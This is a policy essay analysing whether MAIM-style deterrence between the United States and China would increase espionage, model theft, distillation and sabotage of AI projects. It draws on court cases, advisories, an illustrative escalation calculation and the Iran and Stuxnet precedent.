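States and their companies gain from stealing AI technology, or think they do. In early 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). The FBI said the theft was for the benefit of China's government. The trial evidence the Justice Department described covered events from about May 2022 to April 2023, well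 before anyone proposed MAIM.

The larger recent campaigns used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the capabilities of American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind proxy services known as "transfer stations" and switched between access routes when American firms blocked them. The agencies think the copying saved the companies a good deal of time and money.

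Distillation, a common and often legitimate technique, copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they don't say that Beijing ordered them. According to an analysis in the online journal Just Security, outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a given campaign produced.

These cases illustrate the second premise. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of one campaign but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). The American response has also been low on the escalation ladder. The legal publication Lawfare reported that, after Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts exports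 to foreign organisations, would be "on the table". Nobody seems to have proposed a military response.

Rehman writes that the United States and China have both run extensive cyber-espionage campaigns to steal AI-related data and intellectual property. Mueller thinks China might prefer to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, China would prioritize espionage, and sabotage would be counterproductive.

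None of this shows that deterrence causes theft. If intelligence agencies would spy on a rival's AI anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja maintain, MAIM doesn't cause the thefts. This argument is strong for espionage but weaker for sabotage. Cyber commands may routinely prepare to disrupt foreign datacentres, but they don't routinely disrupt them, so MAIM could change their behaviour more.

MAIM could also make sabotage more acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to shift as governments grasp the danger of superintelligence, until a state can easily justify disrupting a rival's attempt to build it. A state caught sabotaging a less threatening project could then offer the same justification, and its victim might find it harder to rally other countries against the saboteur.

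### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much depends on the fear of escalation. Suppose that a state commits a hostile act when its gain is greater than

a·r + p·L

where a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, r is the cost of the victim's ordinary response, p is the chance that the act escalates into a war, and L is what the attacker would lose in that war. The numbers below are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units. Let a = 0.5, r = 2 and L = 1,000.

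If each act has a 1% chance of escalating, the state acts only when it would gain more than 0.5 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11. If greater stability cuts the chance to 0.2%, that threshold falls to 3. Any theft or act of sabotage worth between 3 and 11 then becomes worthwhile.

The overall risk of war may rise even though each act is safer. Two acts a year at 1% each give a 2.0% yearly chance of escalation, if the risks are independent. Twenty acts at 0.2% give 3.9%. At 0.2% per act, stability makes war less likely if it leads to fewer than about ten acts a year, and more likely if it leads to more. The risks would probably not be independent, though. A government that has already discovered five intruders in a year might react more sharply to the sixth, or less sharply because it has grown used to them.

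The model also shows why the dilemma leaves some room for MAIM. If an attack on a rival's project had a 10% chance of starting a war, it would have to be worth 101 to the attacker. No ordinary theft would be worth that much, but a state that valued stopping a bid for dominance at 500 would still attack.

Ordinary penalties make up a larger share of deterrence when escalation is less likely. They account for 1 of the 11 points that deter the attacker when the chance of escalation is 1%, and 1 of 3 when it is 0.2%. To bring the bar back to 11 through penalties alone, the victim would have to make its response nine times as severe, raising r from 2 to 18. Better identification would help much less, since even certainty about who attacked would raise the bar only to 4.

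The fall from 11 to 3 depends on the assumption that, before MAIM becomes more stable, a small attack on an AI project has an appreciable chance of causing a war. Mueller thinks the historical evidence strongly favours the view that wars don't start by accident, which is hard to reconcile with Schelling's account of nuclear risk. If Mueller is right, the chance that a theft would escalate may already be tiny. Cutting it from 0.02% to 0.01%, for example, would lower the bar only from 1.2 to 1.1, so a more stable MAIM would hardly change how much states steal. Governments constantly spy on each other without going to war, so the smaller figures are probably closer to the truth for espionage. They are less likely to hold for sabotage, which does visible harm if the victim discovers it and which the victim could mistake for the start of a larger attack.

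## Do low-level attacks weaken the deterrent or enforce it?

If MAIM led states to spy on, steal from and sabotage one another's AI projects more often, AI companies would suffer. But the deterrent would be weaker only if these attacks made a bid for dominance more attractive or harder to stop, and some of them might make it less attractive.

### Stolen weights and the size of the lead

A state has the most reason to sabotage a rival when it fears the rival will pull far ahead, and stealing the rival's models is one way to keep up. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and might stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. Delaney later argued that if a state can keep stealing weights deep into an intelligence explosion, no state may ever gain a large lead, and none would need to attack. A commenter on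 Wildeford and Delaney's article wrote that weight theft is arguably a maiming attack itself, because it narrows the gap between two states, as sabotage does.

If so, theft helps MAIM in a way that border wars never helped MAD, because each successful theft gives the thief less reason to escalate. Perfect security against theft could therefore be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

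But a stolen model soon goes out of date. If a recursion squeezed a year of ordinary progress into each month, a copy stolen three months ago would be three years behind. Theft is therefore least reassuring during a recursion, when rivals have most to fear. Delaney adds that China has fewer advanced chips and might not keep pace even with the same models. Theft also doesn't reduce the fear that somebody will lose control of a superintelligence. It may make loss of control more likely, since a second state could start its own recursion.

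Theft of AI models has mixed effects on incentives. A leader gains less from racing if its rival will soon have the results, which should discourage a bid for dominance. But theft also lets a state get a frontier model with little effort, while honest restraint earns it nothing. The leader may also respond with secrecy instead of restraint.

Each copy of a model's weights is also another that criminals or terrorists could steal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that publishing the weights may be worse than losing them to a rival state. This is plausible because other states can deter a rival but can't reliably deter a terrorist group. But it depends on the rival guarding the stolen copy at least as well as the original owner did.

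### How victims respond

Victims of theft and sabotage will improve their security, but MAIM works only if projects stay vulnerable. A reader's comment under Delaney's review predicts a few years of persistent, low-level sabotage that delays superintelligence without any agreement to slow down. The reader thinks this period could end if training becomes cheap enough for a state to hide. If efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost roughly $4 million in five years. The period could also end if AI coding agents test a laboratory's entire codebase for flaws and replace the employees whom foreign spies would otherwise recruit. China, reluctant to escalate further, would then speed up its own project.

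States may also run out of ways to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side uses up its methods while the other strengthens its defences. A hacker who exploits a flaw risks showing the victim what to fix. A state that used its best methods on a rival's commercial chatbot might have none left to stop a recursion. This is perhaps the most direct way petty sabotage could defeat MAIM. However, intelligence agencies understand this problem and have reason to save their best methods for something important.

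Hendrycks's answer in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* is to limit the security that laboratories seek. He favours protection against terrorists and insiders (level 3 or 4 on RAND's security scale) over protection against superpowers (level 5), which he calls "a remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less crucial. But the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on depends partly on insiders. A laboratory that screens its staff for people working with a criminal gang will probably also catch some who work for a foreign government.

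Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state that hardens its projects anyway to lose research as a result and, if it also refuses to negotiate, to reveal its hostility. It would lose the research whatever its motive, but hardening is evidence of hostility only if states with innocent projects don't harden them too.

Hardening could quickly lose its value as evidence of a bid for dominance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one AI power in ten is preparing a bid, and that 90% of those powers harden their projects. If only 10% of the others harden, half of all the powers that harden are preparing a bid. If constant attacks lead 80% of the others to harden, that share falls to 11%, and a rival that treated hardening as proof of a bid would usually be wrong.

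Some forms of hardening would still look suspicious. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that a state could threaten to maim any project that tried to build a large underground datacentre. Few companies would build one just to stop petty theft, and satellites might spot the construction. Better software security, by contrast, has an innocent explanation and is much harder to see.

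Hardening can be dangerous even if it doesn't keep everyone out. *Against racing to AGI* notes that it might defeat some attackers and not others. A state that could no longer reach a threatening project through computer networks or spies might see few alternatives to force, even if a more skilled rival still had several.

### Accident, crime or attack

Training runs often fail or disappoint for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues recognise gives saboteurs cover. A developer that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for its own bug. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version. That limits the damage, but it is easier to see that a run has gone wrong than to find out why.

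Spying is also ambiguous, because an intruder who wants to copy a model needs much the same access as one who wants to corrupt it. Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to get there first. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but Arnold notes that botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. It is unclear whether China and the United States would accept espionage to keep MAIM stable.

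Even a successful spy may draw the wrong conclusion. Arnold gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. They could also miss a real advance from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less computing power than they expected. A state that fears sabotage may spread false information to make its projects look weaker. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities cannot be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that existing assessments are often wrong.

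Proxies make it harder to know whom to blame. Delaney imagines China secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a datacentre's connection to the power grid, which investigators might mistake for ordinary crime. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. Russia could leave evidence that pointed to China.

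Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race to superintelligence, and in any race, poor visibility would tempt frightened states to attack early. But if MAIM increases the number of intrusions, it also creates more chances for a mistake. Although denial works without attribution, a government that wrongly blames China may still retaliate against it.

Low-level sabotage could also relieve some of the pressure to retaliate militarily. The commenter on Delaney's review expects American officials to answer a cyberattack with cyberattacks, because that would be easier and less risky than widening the conflict. Hawks who wanted a military response would have to persuade those officials as well as the doves. This is plausible as long as the damage stays modest and the attacker has something worth attacking in return.

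### Sabotage as a warning in Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja think, as Delaney does, that an early attack can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. Covert attacks are poor warnings, because a victim that mistakes sabotage for a fault learns nothing from it, and one sabotaged every month can't tell which incident was a warning about a recursion. The attacker could privately admit responsibility and explain its demand, but it would give up the deniability that made the attack safe.

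In two tabletop exercises about advanced AI described in MIRI's essay, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides treated the sabotage as an ongoing setback rather than a reason to stop, and carried on at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development altogether, but acknowledges that this is a small sample of people playing roles.

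Iran's nuclear programme provides a longer record, and Hendrycks and Khoja use it as an analogy for preemption under MAIM. The Stuxnet worm wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, which Abecassis estimates was about 11% of the machines it could have hit. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. After an explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

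In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership, and the United States then hit three nuclear sites with bombers and submarine-launched missiles. Iran soon suspended cooperation with international inspectors. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began another war against Iran.

If the attackers meant the sabotage as a warning, it did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment. It may have bought time, and the fear of a larger attack may be one reason Iran did not build a bomb. Iran advanced step by step towards the capacity to make one, which is how critics of MAIM expect a state to approach a recursion. Years of covert attacks did not remove the pressure for open war, and the open attacks left inspectors able to see much less of the programme. Sabotage is harder to blame for Iran's decision to put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, because Iran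 was building the plant before anyone discovered Stuxnet.

Iran is an imperfect test because it had no nuclear weapons. American and Israeli leaders could escalate to air strikes without fearing a nuclear response, which they could not rule out if the target were China. Both attackers also had far stronger forces than Iran, whereas the premise of MAIM is that each side can disable the other's projects. The United States and China might therefore stop at a lower level of escalation than the United States and Israel did, either because they had settled their differences or because they were afraid to go further.

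*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme among the precedents for MAIM. This case is closer in one respect, because North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Nobody has since bombed its nuclear sites. If a nuclear-armed state can deter air strikes, MAIM would have to rely on covert sabotage and cyberattacks, which slowed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it.

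### Remedies and their effect on low-level conflict

MAIM allows for sabotage at first, in the hope that states will rely on it less over time. An agreed escalation ladder would help a victim interpret an attack, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of attacks. Verification could reduce it, because a state that can inspect a datacentre has less reason to break into it. Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* proposes that AIs inspect a project's code and report only a single bit, a yes or no on whether it complies. The inspecting state could then check compliance while learning almost nothing worth stealing.

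MIRI objects that the plan for obtaining inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival open its datacentres, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis suggests that states might have to threaten assets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, which would widen the conflict. The circularity objection is weaker if spying already gives states a rough idea of what their rivals are doing, as Hendrycks and Khoja think it does while laboratories remain insecure.

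Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacentres. Foreign governments can observe a chip factory more easily than an algorithm, so they would have less need to place spies inside laboratories. If the line held, there would also be fewer dangerous models to steal. But an earlier line would delay many of AI's benefits, and states would have to threaten activities that their rivals consider normal. Moving the line now would also require reversing a good deal of existing construction.

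*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, suggests lengthening the breakout time, which is the time a state would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. States could dismantle datacentres and chip plants, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also ban datacentres in bunkers or on submarines. Governments would then have more time to investigate suspicious activity before attacking, so a misreading would be less likely to cause a war. But shutting down chip plants would require far more cooperation than the rest of MAIM does.

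If the United States and China promised not to attack each other's AI progress, as Mazarr proposes, a saboteur could no longer claim to be enforcing an accepted rule. Spying would continue under this proposal, which also calls for Washington to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI. Covert sabotage might continue too, since a state could break the promise and deny it. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and therefore relies mainly on resilience.

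Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, also relies on resilience, along with US preparations to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A rival gains little by damaging a datacentre whose work can quickly move elsewhere, so petty sabotage should become less attractive. A country that can counter its rival's new weapons also has less reason to attack out of fear. But resilience would make a reckless recursion harder to stop. It might also make theft easier, because a developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places to protect against sabotage has more places to guard against thieves.
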